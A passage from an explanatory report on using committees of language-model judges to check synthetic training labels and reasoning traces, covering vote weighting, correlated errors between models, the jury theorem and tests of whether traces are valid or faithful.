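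A smaller committee, with nine verdicts from three developers' models, cost $2.08 per 1,000 items, compared with $22.83 for the full committee. The average committee of that size was about 1.5 percentage points less accurate, which might send roughly 190 more items to the expert. At 10 to 50 cents each, those reviews would cost less than the $264 saved on model costs, but a weaker committee might also confirm more wrong labels.

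### When the committee contradicts the label

Scarinci and colleagues' counts also show whether the generator or the committee was right in the contested cases, although they do not give this breakdown. The generator got 946 labels wrong. The committee had the right answer for 786 of these and was also wrong on the other 160. It made 630 errors in all, so in the remaining 470 cases it was wrong and the original label was right.

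| Expert's decision on the contested items | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right, original label wrong | 786 | 55.5% |
| Original label right, committee wrong | 470 | 33.2% |
| Both wrong | 160 | 11.3% |

These figures seem to conflict with the 98.0% precision that Scarinci and colleagues report for "bad label detection", but that number appears to measure something else. They explain it to mean that the committee is almost always right when it flags a label as incorrect, but INCORRECT in this dataset is a verdict on the claim about the product, not on the generator's label.

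The paper's table of errors gives the same precision of 98.0%. The committee answered INCORRECT for 1,782 claims whose true label was CORRECT or INCORRECT, and 1,747 of them were incorrect. The table also gives the reported recall of 95.2%. Both figures leave out every claim whose true label or committee verdict was UNKNOWN. Counting the 128 claims that the committee called INCORRECT when the true label was UNKNOWN lowers the precision to 91.5%. Of the 1,416 labels the committee contested, 946 were wrong, so its precision in detecting wrong labels is only 66.8%.

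A committee that is right on 95.0% of all items can still be right on barely half of the items where it contradicts the label, because most of its correct answers agree with correct labels. Every contradiction involves a mistake by the generator, the committee or both. Here the generator made 946 mistakes and the committee made 630, so committee mistakes were bound to cause a large share of the contradictions.

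A pipeline that automatically replaces every contested label with the committee's answer swaps the generator's errors for the committee's. In SynthAVE, this would have cut the known errors by a third, from 946 to 630, but it would also have spoiled 470 good labels. With a better generator that made only 500 errors, relabelling with the same committee would probably make the data worse. Discarding all the contested items would remove 11% of the data, including all of the known errors and the 470 items with good labels. When data is easy to generate, that is probably better than relabelling.

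A developer could also relabel only when the committee is nearly unanimous. The committee's accuracy did rise with its level of agreement:

| Judges supporting the committee's answer | Items | Committee's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 172 | 65.1% |
| 50–70% | 1,198 | 79.5% |
| 70–85% | 1,398 | 91.1% |
| Over 85% | 9,958 | 98.8% |

These percentages are too optimistic as a guide to relabelling, because they cover all items and the committee's answer counted as right wherever it matched the generator's. Even above 85% agreement, the committee made about 120 errors, all on contested items. The 4,612 unanimous verdicts have a reported accuracy of 100%, but the committee seems to have matched the label in all of them, so they are no evidence of whether a unanimous committee is right when it contradicts a label.

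Some of the errors came from judges reading too much into a product text. For example, the committee answered CORRECT to a claim that a wall clock had no alarm, but the right label was UNKNOWN because the text didn't mention an alarm. Such errors were more common for some products than others. The committee's error rate was 14.5% for wall art and 1.0% for swimwear, though these rates are rough because they come from only 62 and 98 items. Scarinci and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds or human review for the attributes that cause the most trouble.

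Disagreement can also expose mistakes in labels written by people. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams. They manually reviewed every question on which at most one model matched the official answer key and found two wrong answers in the keys, both for a 2011 exam for high-school students in Arkansas. For one question about three sampling methods, the key had put simple random and stratified sampling in the wrong order.

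The other reviewed questions had correct keys. Some were hard, some depended on an image, and some needed a result from an earlier question that the models couldn't see. A program that replaced the key whenever nearly every model disagreed with it would have replaced these correct keys with wrong ones. The search may also have missed some wrong keys, because it skipped any question on which two or more models chose the official answer.

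### Weighting votes by reliability

A plain majority treats a verifier that is right 90% of the time the same as one that is right 60% of the time. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) works out the best weights. For a question with two possible answers and verifiers that err independently, each verifier's weight should be proportional to the log-odds of its accuracy:

weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

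A verifier with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, one with 70% gets 0.85, and one that guesses at random gets 0. The 90% verifier should therefore outvote two 70% verifiers, whose combined weight is 1.69, but not three, whose combined weight is 2.54. If all the verifiers are equally accurate, a plain majority vote is the best rule.

The difficulty is that the developers usually don't know how accurate each verifier is on new data. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate this from the votes alone. They were thinking of patient records, where several observers may note different answers and nobody knows the true one. A typical version works as follows:

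1. Take the majority answer on each item as a provisional truth.
2. For each verifier, count how often it gives each answer for each provisional true label.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every item. A verifier that has looked reliable now has more influence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The method estimates separate error rates for each label, which would suit a task like SynthAVE. If a verifier often answers UNKNOWN as a hedge, the method will give its UNKNOWN votes little weight but may still give its INCORRECT votes a lot. Scarinci and colleagues used a simple majority vote and left weighting for later work.

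*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system based on a similar idea, and uses it to combine 33 open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some were ordinary language models acting as judges, and others were reward models, which are trained to score answers. Weaver first turns all the outputs into yes/no votes and drops verifiers that give the same vote too often to be informative. It then estimates the reliability of the rest from how often each pair agrees, and combines their votes into a probability that the answer is right.

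The second step relies on an equation for each pair of verifiers:

P(both accept) = P(right) × a₁ × a₂ + P(wrong) × f₁ × f₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are the shares of right answers that the two verifiers accept, and f₁ and f₂ are the shares of wrong answers they accept. In the earlier example, 90% of items are right, and each verifier accepts 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Two independent verifiers would then both accept 81.6% of items, compared with 76.6% if their votes were unrelated to each other or to the truth. Weaver in effect uses such differences, across many pairs, to find the values of a and f that best fit the votes.

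The equation holds only if the verifiers' mistakes are independent given the right answer. If two verifiers agree because they make the same mistakes, the method treats their agreement as evidence that both are reliable and gives them more weight. An independent verifier that correctly disagrees with them will look unreliable and get less weight. Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much weighting helps a committee with strongly correlated errors. Nine models from seven families each judged 1,000 items in four tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two answers.

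| Task | Plain majority | Dawid–Skene | Weighted by known accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The weights hardly changed the results, and Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a plain majority on MNLI. But this is a fairly weak test of weighting by accuracy. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so using them directly as weights is almost the same as giving each judge one vote. Log-odds would have separated the judges more but would not have removed their shared mistakes either.

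Weaver's verifiers were much less alike, with success rates that differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that weights learned from plenty of labelled data beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. When they learned the weights from only 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average, so Weaver uses its few labels for simpler tasks, such as estimating how many answers are right. Weighting seems most useful when some verifiers are much better than others and their errors are not too similar.

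Weaver's main results also come from choosing among answers rather than filtering training data. In *Weaver*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 100 times. At least one answer was right for 82.8% of the questions. Choosing the most common answer gave 45.5% accuracy, and choosing with Weaver gave 72.1%. Weaver only has to rank a good answer first for this task, but to filter training data it would have to decide whether each answer is good enough to keep, including on questions where all the answers are wrong.

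Developers with some expert labels can use them to find the most accurate verifiers and drop the others, or to calibrate the whole committee so that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that calibrating the full committee is usually better. Kohli's table is a reason to also compare the calibrated committee with the best single verifier, which the same labels would help identify.

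### Extra checks for close votes

Experts and other costly checks can't cover every item, so it is natural to use them where the committee is nearly evenly split. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) tested this on computer programs, where running the code provides a different kind of evidence. Seven models wrote 3,241 solutions to 463 programming problems, and seven other models judged each solution's correctness without running it. Shu then ran the first 20% of each problem's tests and replaced one judge's vote with the result. The full set of tests determined whether each solution was actually correct.

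Replacing a randomly chosen vote with the partial tests' verdict raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points on the 4–3 splits. It had no effect on other items, because changing one vote can't reverse a majority of 5–2 or more. The gain came from the tests' higher accuracy on the 4–3 splits, where they were right 81.7% of the time and the committee only 62.1%. Always replacing a vote on the majority side lets the tests decide every 4–3 split. This raised overall accuracy from 82.44% to 85.62%, and Shu had to run the tests on only 16.2% of the items.

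One problem was to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. A model solved it correctly with a short formula, but the judges rejected the solution 4–3, and one of them supported its vote with a faulty derivation. The solution passed the partial tests, which reversed the decision.

In this experiment, however, ignoring the committee would have worked better. The partial tests alone were right on 87.60% of all items, and the best single judge on 87.16%. Running the tests took about 49 milliseconds per solution, compared with 5.7 seconds for one judge's verdict, so there was little reason to save them for close votes. Saving extra evidence for close votes makes more sense when that evidence is expensive, such as an expert's review.

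The tests were also unusually well suited to correcting this committee. They were part of the full set that defined the right answer, so they could miss a bug but could never reject a correct solution. The judges rejected 33.7% of correct solutions on close votes, compared with 7.5% on other votes. An expert or a database search can make both kinds of error, so it might help less.

Experts can sometimes settle many close votes at once by clarifying how a category is defined. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) has six models sort text into categories and ranks the categories by how much the models disagree about them. Experts then work on the written definitions of the most disputed categories, for example by checking proposed changes or answering questions about unclear points. If a vague definition caused the disagreement, correcting it probably takes less work than reviewing the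 affected items one by one.

Most of the errors, though, are outside the close votes. Shu's committee was wrong on 38% of the 4–3 splits and 14% of the other items, but there were five times as many of the latter. A rule that checks only close votes would miss the 370 errors, out of 569, that the committee made on the other items.

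## Why agreement between models overstates certainty

How much confidence a clear majority deserves depends largely on whether the verifiers make the same mistakes.

### The jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents a version in which a group chooses between two answers by majority vote. Every member has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and the members' errors are independent. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

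Accuracy rises quickly with committee size. If each verifier is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, a vote of nine 98.0% and a vote of 21 99.9%. The theorem also implies that adding verifiers lowers accuracy when each is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right only 35.2% of the time, and larger committees do worse still.

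Keeping verifiers from seeing each other's answers doesn't guarantee independence, because votes can be correlated through a common cause even if no voter influences another. For human voters, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives examples such as shared evidence, shared concepts and a noisy or hot room. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence condition fails in practically every courtroom. The condition requires that jurors' votes have no common cause except the defendant's actual guilt or innocence, but jurors all see the same evidence, and if it is misleading it can mislead all of them.

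The members of a model committee probably have even more in common. They receive the same question, often with the same instructions, and learned from much of the same text. A badly worded question or a widespread misconception can therefore mislead most of them at once.

Suppose that verifiers are right 85% of the time on nine tenths of the items, but only 35% of the time on the other tenth, where something in the question misleads them. Each verifier is right 80% of the time overall. Even if the votes are otherwise independent, a majority of nine is right 91.2% of the time, compared with 98.0% if each verifier had an 80% chance of being right on every item. A majority of 21 does slightly worse, at 90.8%, because extra votes make the committee more likely to choose the wrong answer on the misleading items. As more verifiers are added, accuracy approaches 90%.

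### How often two verifiers miss the same error

Error correlation measures how far two verifiers are wrong on the same items. In Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, a standard formula turns it into the share of wrong items that get past both. If the verifiers accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the wrong items and their errors have correlation r, then:

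P(both accept a wrong item) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

Suppose two verifiers each accept 20% of wrong items, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average that Scarinci and colleagues measured between pairs of their 21 judge configurations. Both verifiers would then accept 9.8% of wrong items (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.2 × 0.8), compared with 4% if their errors were independent. When the first verifier accepts a wrong item, the second also accepts it 49% of the time, so adding the second removes about half of the remaining errors instead of four fifths. This is only an illustration, because the 0.36 covers all kinds of mistakes, not just false acceptances.

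Verifiers' individual accuracies are a poor guide to how often they miss the same errors. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two verifiers that miss 10% and 5% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.5% of wrong items get past both, but if the weaker one misses every error the better one misses, 5% do.

Correlation also weakens the voting rules, which were compared earlier on the assumption that mistakes are independent. The correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often three verifiers all miss an error, so the right-hand column below uses a common model, the beta-binomial, in which some items are harder than others for every verifier.

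| Rule for accepting an item | Wrong items accepted if errors are independent | Wrong items accepted if r = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier accepts it | 20% | 20% |
| At least two of three accept it | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| All three accept it | 0.8% | 6.1% |

A majority vote of three verifiers now catches only slightly more errors than a single verifier. Requiring all three to agree still helps a good deal, but about eight times as many wrong items pass as would if the verifiers' errors were independent.

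### Counting effective votes

Kohli expresses the same problem as a number of effective votes, using a formula from survey sampling. For k verifiers whose errors have an average correlation of r:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average varies by chance. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by n. Averaging k correlated votes divides it by only k / (1 + (k − 1)r), so the committee reduces chance variation as much as that many independent votes would. The formula gives k votes when r = 0 and one vote when r = 1. As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, the upper limit for any committee with that correlation.

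| Committee | Verdicts per item | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, as an illustration | 3 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Kohli's judges on MNLI | 9 | 0.391 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| SynthAVE | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few members. Five of Kohli's judges supply 1.96 effective votes on average, and adding the other four raises that by only 0.22.

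In SynthAVE, the correlation was 0.53 between different prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models. Three prompts for one model are therefore equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes, while one prompt for each of three models is equivalent to about 1.8. This fits the earlier finding that three models are more accurate than one model asked in three ways.

The true correlation in SynthAVE is probably somewhat higher than 0.36. If most of the committee shared the generator's mistake, the pipeline accepted the wrong label, so the verifiers that made the mistake counted as right.

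The number of effective votes also measures only how much chance variation the committee removes, not how accurate it is. A committee of poor verifiers with independent errors would have many effective votes and still give poor verdicts.

### Nine judges against 100 annotators

Kohli scored nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, on the three language tasks. The items came from ChaosNLI, an unusually detailed dataset in which 100 people labelled every item, and Kohli used the most common human answer as the gold label.

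On MNLI, the task of deciding how two sentences relate, Kohli found that all nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. The beta-binomial model, given only the judges' average error rate and correlation, predicts 288 and 47, so it seems a reasonable description of how the judges' mistakes cluster.

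The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 90.9% of these verdicts were right. If the judges had been equally accurate but independent, about 99.98% of their unanimous verdicts would have been right. So a developer who treated unanimity as near-proof would have accepted 29 wrong verdicts, instead of practically none. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other items.

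As the earlier table showed, the full committee barely beat its best member on MNLI and lost to it on the other three tasks. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched Claude's, raised the committee's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, and six of the nine possible removals helped at least a little.

Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error patterns as the real ones and found that their majority would have been right about 94% of the time on MNLI, compared with 72.0% for the real majority. The two weighting methods compared earlier closed at most 11% of this kind of gap on any task. Kohli also tried weights that reduce the influence of judges with correlated errors. These raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%, so they are hard to recommend.

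Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers hardly changed the correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it from 0.391 to 0.456, and the committee's accuracy fell to 69.2%. This is evidence against asking judges to reason step by step by default, at least for short judgements about language.

However, these items are harder than most training data is likely to be. Kohli drew them in equal thirds from items with low, medium and high disagreement among human annotators, so many have no clearly right answer. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of the annotators had given the committee's answer, so some of the answers counted as errors are minority readings of an ambiguous sentence.

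Ambiguity doesn't explain everything, though. On the 179 clearer items, the judges still supplied only 2.7 effective votes. They supplied 2.0 on RewardBench, whose labels don't depend on a vote among annotators. Ten people drawn from the same pool of annotators would supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three language tasks.

### How SynthAVE's committee beat all its members

Scarinci and colleagues found nearly the same error correlation, yet their committee was more accurate than any of its members.

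Both results can hold because a given correlation does less harm when the individual verifiers are more accurate. The average SynthAVE judge had an error rate of 12.0%, and the beta-binomial model predicts that voting would cut this to 7.6%, slightly below the best single judge's 7.9%. For Kohli's judges on MNLI, it predicts a much smaller proportional improvement, from 32.5% to 29.1%. That would leave the committee slightly less accurate than its best judge, which had an error rate of 28.2%.

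SynthAVE's committee did better than predicted, with an error rate of 4.8%, but part of this advantage comes from the reference labels, most of which were kept because the committee agreed with the generator. Scarinci and colleagues estimate from the expert's audit that 2.1% of the final labels are wrong, all of them among those kept because of this agreement. Since the committee agreed with these wrong labels, counting them as errors raises its error rate to about 6.9%. The committee would still be more accurate than its best member unless that member was right on roughly three quarters of the mislabeled items.

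The tasks are also quite different. A product text usually makes clear whether a laptop stand is silver, so verifiers that read it correctly can outvote one that misreads it. Voting helps less when a sentence's wording leads every verifier to the same questionable reading.

The same difference affects how strongly a unanimous vote supports a label. The expert who audited SynthAVE's accepted labels found no errors among 100 unanimous ones, all of which the generator also supported. A second annotator, who did not see the expert's decisions, found none either. This result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

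A committee can be useful even when its best member is more accurate. Kohli needed gold labels to find out which judge was best, and the committee on MNLI was about 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge. A committee therefore gives a developer without labels some protection against picking a weak judge.

### The same wrong answer

Two models can both be wrong and still disagree, if they choose different wrong answers. So when verifiers answer without seeing the generator's label, a wrong label passes only if they make the same mistake as the generator.

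*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM and 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
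|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

The random baseline is rather low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. But the reason models agree doesn't matter for filtering data. If a generator and a blind verifier resemble an average pair on HELM, the verifier will confirm the generator's wrong label on 60% of the questions that both get wrong.

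Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, agree on wrong answers at a rate of about 74%. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second good model is less likely to expose the ones that remain.

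Company and model names are also unreliable guides to whether two models make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Shared wrong answers also distort evaluation. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. A committee that checks a stronger generator may reject good labels for the same reason.

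The pattern also appears in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, without internet access, on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

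Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to correlated errors, but weak members probably contributed too. The models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, yet their votes counted equally. The committee beat 11 of its 15 members and was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the average member. A vote among only the four strongest models, which all scored above 85%, would have been a fairer test of whether voting can help.

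At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Their hardest questions illustrate shared causes of error. Two were about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. One question had a faulty option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Changing the verifiers won't fix a question like that, and a committee may even agree on an answer to it.

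Verifiers of a different design can share errors as well. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict but writes no text. They compared 84 of its most confident errors in rating essays, dialogues and other texts with the verdicts of three ordinary language models. The language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Many of these items were debatable, since human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 that had several raters. Still, combining the judges' verdicts never clearly improved on the most accurate single judge.

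### Why a different model family helps less than expected

Choosing verifiers from different model families is the usual remedy for shared errors. The benefit depends a great deal on what the alternative is.

| Study | Closer pairs | Correlation in closer pairs | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarinci and colleagues | Same model, different prompts | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Kohli (MNLI) | Two models from one developer | 0.44 | 0.39 |
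| Gorbett and colleagues | Two models from one family | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Using a second model instead of a second prompt makes a large difference, while choosing an unrelated model over a related one makes less difference. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether the lower correlation leads to fewer shared errors. They had 15 open models from five families judge true and false claims from five datasets. For this comparison they used probes instead of the models' written verdicts. Probes are simple classifiers, trained here to tell true claims from false ones based on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both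 accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The joint-error formula explains why. Correlation affects only the second term, which accounted for about half of the shared errors. The first term depends only on how accurate the two models are. In the earlier example, where both verifiers accept 20% of wrong items, replacing one with a verifier from another family lowers r from 0.36 to 0.26 and the joint rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. This gain disappears if the new verifier accepts 26% of wrong items. If r stays at 0.36 but the second verifier accepts only 15% of wrong items, the joint rate falls slightly further, to 8.1%.

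Part of Gorbett and colleagues' result came from this kind of trade. Two of the five families had only one model each, and these less accurate than average models appeared only in cross-family pairs. Without them, the first type of probe still showed a reduction, from 9.8% to 8.9%, but the second showed no change, at 8.4%. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer therefore learns much more by measuring a particular pair's shared errors on similar data than by checking who made the models.

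These results do not contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that a verifier should come from a different family than the generator. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge fixed claims, not answers that one of the models had written. They expect errors may correlate more when a model checks generated text, so how much a verifier differs from the generator may matter more than how much two verifiers differ from each other.

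### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Measuring shared errors normally requires gold labels, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of these errors without them. They pair each claim with its opposite so that exactly one is true. In one pair, the first claim is that 61 is a smaller number than 72, and the second is that it is a larger one. They then ask each model about the two claims separately. A model that labels both true must be wrong about one, even if we don't know which. If two models each label both claims true, they must have made the same error.

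They illustrate this with 100 such pairs. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so their true rate of shared false acceptance is 10%. In 6 of these 10, both models also accept the true claim. The developer can count these 6 without labels, and so knows that the rate is at least 6%.

| What the two models do | Pairs | Can the developer detect the shared error? |
|---|---|---|
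| Both accept both claims | 6 | Yes |
| Both accept the false claim, but at least one rejects the true claim | 4 | No |
| At least one rejects the false claim | 90 | There is no shared false acceptance |

The other 4 errors go undetected because at least one model gives a consistent but wrong answer. It might accept that 61 is larger and reject that it is smaller, which looks the same as correctly accepting one claim and rejecting its opposite. If only one of the two models contradicts itself, the developer knows that this model made a mistake, but not that the other model made it too.

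Further analysis of the same verdicts cannot reveal mistakes that the models share. When the models all choose the false claim in a pair, those same verdicts would be correct if that claim were true. To detect the mistake, the developer would need a gold label or other evidence from outside the committee.

The test works best on models that contradict themselves. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' yes-or-no outputs directly, the test detected 71% to 98% of shared false acceptances, depending on the dataset. Much of this success came from the models answering yes too often, and correcting for that lowered the range to 30% to 78%. A verifier that has learned to answer opposite claims consistently will produce a low count even if it is often wrong, so a low count is not evidence that shared errors are rare.

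Each pair also needs exactly one true claim. Otherwise, accepting both no longer proves a shared false acceptance. In SynthAVE, "the stand is silver" and "the stand is black" would not work as a pair, because the stand could be blue or the text might not give a colour. A better pair would be "the text states that the stand is silver" and "the text does not state that the stand is silver". For a question about the most prudent trade, it may be hard to write an exact opposite.

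To look for errors that this test misses, a developer can review the agreed items on which the models are least confident. Gorbett and colleagues ranked jointly accepted claims by how close the less certain of the two probes was to changing its verdict. With the first type of probe, 23.2% of the least certain tenth were false, compared with 10.2% of all jointly accepted claims. An expert reviewing that tenth would therefore find about twice as many false claims as one checking the same number at random, but the method requires access to the models' internal activity and labelled data to train the probes.

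## Checking reasoning traces

The committees described so far mostly checked labels. A reasoning trace is harder to verify because it can contain a dozen separate claims, and it may reach the right answer even if some of them are false.

### Four questions about one trace

Take this question as an illustration. A trader has $20,000 and will risk 1% of it on one trade. She buys shares at $50 and places a stop order to sell them if the price falls to $46. Assuming the sale goes through at $46, how many shares can she buy? A model answers 50 and gives this trace:

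1. One per cent of $20,000 is $200.
2. Selling at $46 loses $4 a share.
3. A stop order guarantees the sale price, so she cannot lose more than $4 a share.
4. $200 divided by $4 is 50, so she can buy 50 shares.

The answer is right, but the claim about the stop order is false. An ordinary stop order triggers a sale at whatever price the market then offers. If bad news makes the shares open at $40 the next morning, she loses $500 instead of $200.

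Someone checking this trace can ask four questions:

- **Is the answer right?** Yes, 50 is correct.
- **Is each step valid?** A valid step follows from the question and the earlier steps. The arithmetic is valid, and the limit of $4 a share would follow if the guarantee existed.
- **Is each outside fact supported?** No. A broker's description of stop orders would contradict the guarantee.
- **Does the text reflect how the model reached its answer?** This property is called faithfulness. The model may have worked through the steps, or it may have recognised a familiar type of problem and written the explanation to fit.

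A committee can test the answer by solving the problem blind, and it can test validity by reading the steps. It can test facts only if its members know them or can look them up, as the medical verifier with search did. It can't test faithfulness by reading, because two models could write the same trace after very different internal computations, and a verifier that sees only the text can't tell them apart.

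### Right answers with invalid traces

An outcome check deals only with the first of these questions. To measure what it misses, researchers need traces in which a program can check every step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, which generates artificial word problems about things like the number of organs in each animal in a salt marsh. iGSM records which quantities each calculation should use. A program can then check that a trace defines every quantity before using it, takes the right inputs at each step, calculates correctly and ends with the required quantity.

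Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model from scratch using only valid traces for problems that needed up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level, including levels harder than any in training.

| Operations needed | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

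A wrong step can still give the right answer if two quantities happen to have the same value. In one of the problems, the number of manatees in the marsh equals the number of salivary glands in each manatee, so a step that adds manatees instead of glands still gets the right result.

Simple checks of the text would catch only some of these traces. Of the 750 invalid ones at the hardest level, 366 had visible faults, mostly sentences that the program could not parse. None contained an arithmetic error. The other 384 looked fine until the program compared them with the problem, and nearly all used the wrong inputs. If a developer kept only the traces with right answers and removed the visibly faulty ones, 19% of the remaining traces (384 of 2,010) would still be invalid.

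The 31.6% figure comes from a model with only 124 million parameters and is not an estimate for today's large models. All the arithmetic was modulo 23, so there were only 23 possible answers and lucky matches were fairly common, though they are even more likely on a multiple-choice question with four options. The increase with difficulty probably generalizes better, which is a problem for developers because they often want synthetic traces for the problems that models find hardest.

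### What a reader of the text cannot see

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately bad traces, including one model that learned from problems paired with the traces of unrelated problems. It still answered 81.7% of problems within the training range correctly, although every trace it wrote was about the wrong problem. A model trained to give only the answer reached 87.6%, so the written steps were mostly unnecessary on easy problems.

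Another model learned from traces in which the tokens of the opening sentences, about a fifth of the text, were randomly shuffled. None of its traces passed the check, yet it answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces and 17.7% for the one that wrote no trace. Text that makes no sense to a reader can apparently still help a model reach its answer. These results show that a trace's meaning to a reader is a poor guide to its role in producing the answer, though Puduppully and colleagues point out that the experiments do not measure faithfulness.

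Testing faithfulness requires access to the model that wrote the trace. With that access, researchers can change a step and see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's internal computation. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, mapped which internal features influenced each step that Llama 3.1 8B wrote, and trained a classifier to recognise the patterns behind wrong steps. Given one wrong and one right step from grade-school word problems, the classifier gave the wrong one a higher error score 70.2% of the time. The best alternative, which used the model's output probabilities, did so 62.6% of the time. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier would have to flag about 80% of the right ones. The classifier was also trained to predict whether a step is correct, so its score doesn't show whether the step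 is faithful.

Faithfulness probably matters less for training data than for monitoring a model's behaviour. A sound worked solution is a good example to learn from even if its writer found the answer some other way.

### Finding the false step in physics solutions

Tests on artificial problems don't show how often strong models make such mistakes on real ones. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps. (Yeadon also led the earlier test in which false reference solutions misled model markers.) Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the 237 traces, while two models separately debated all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

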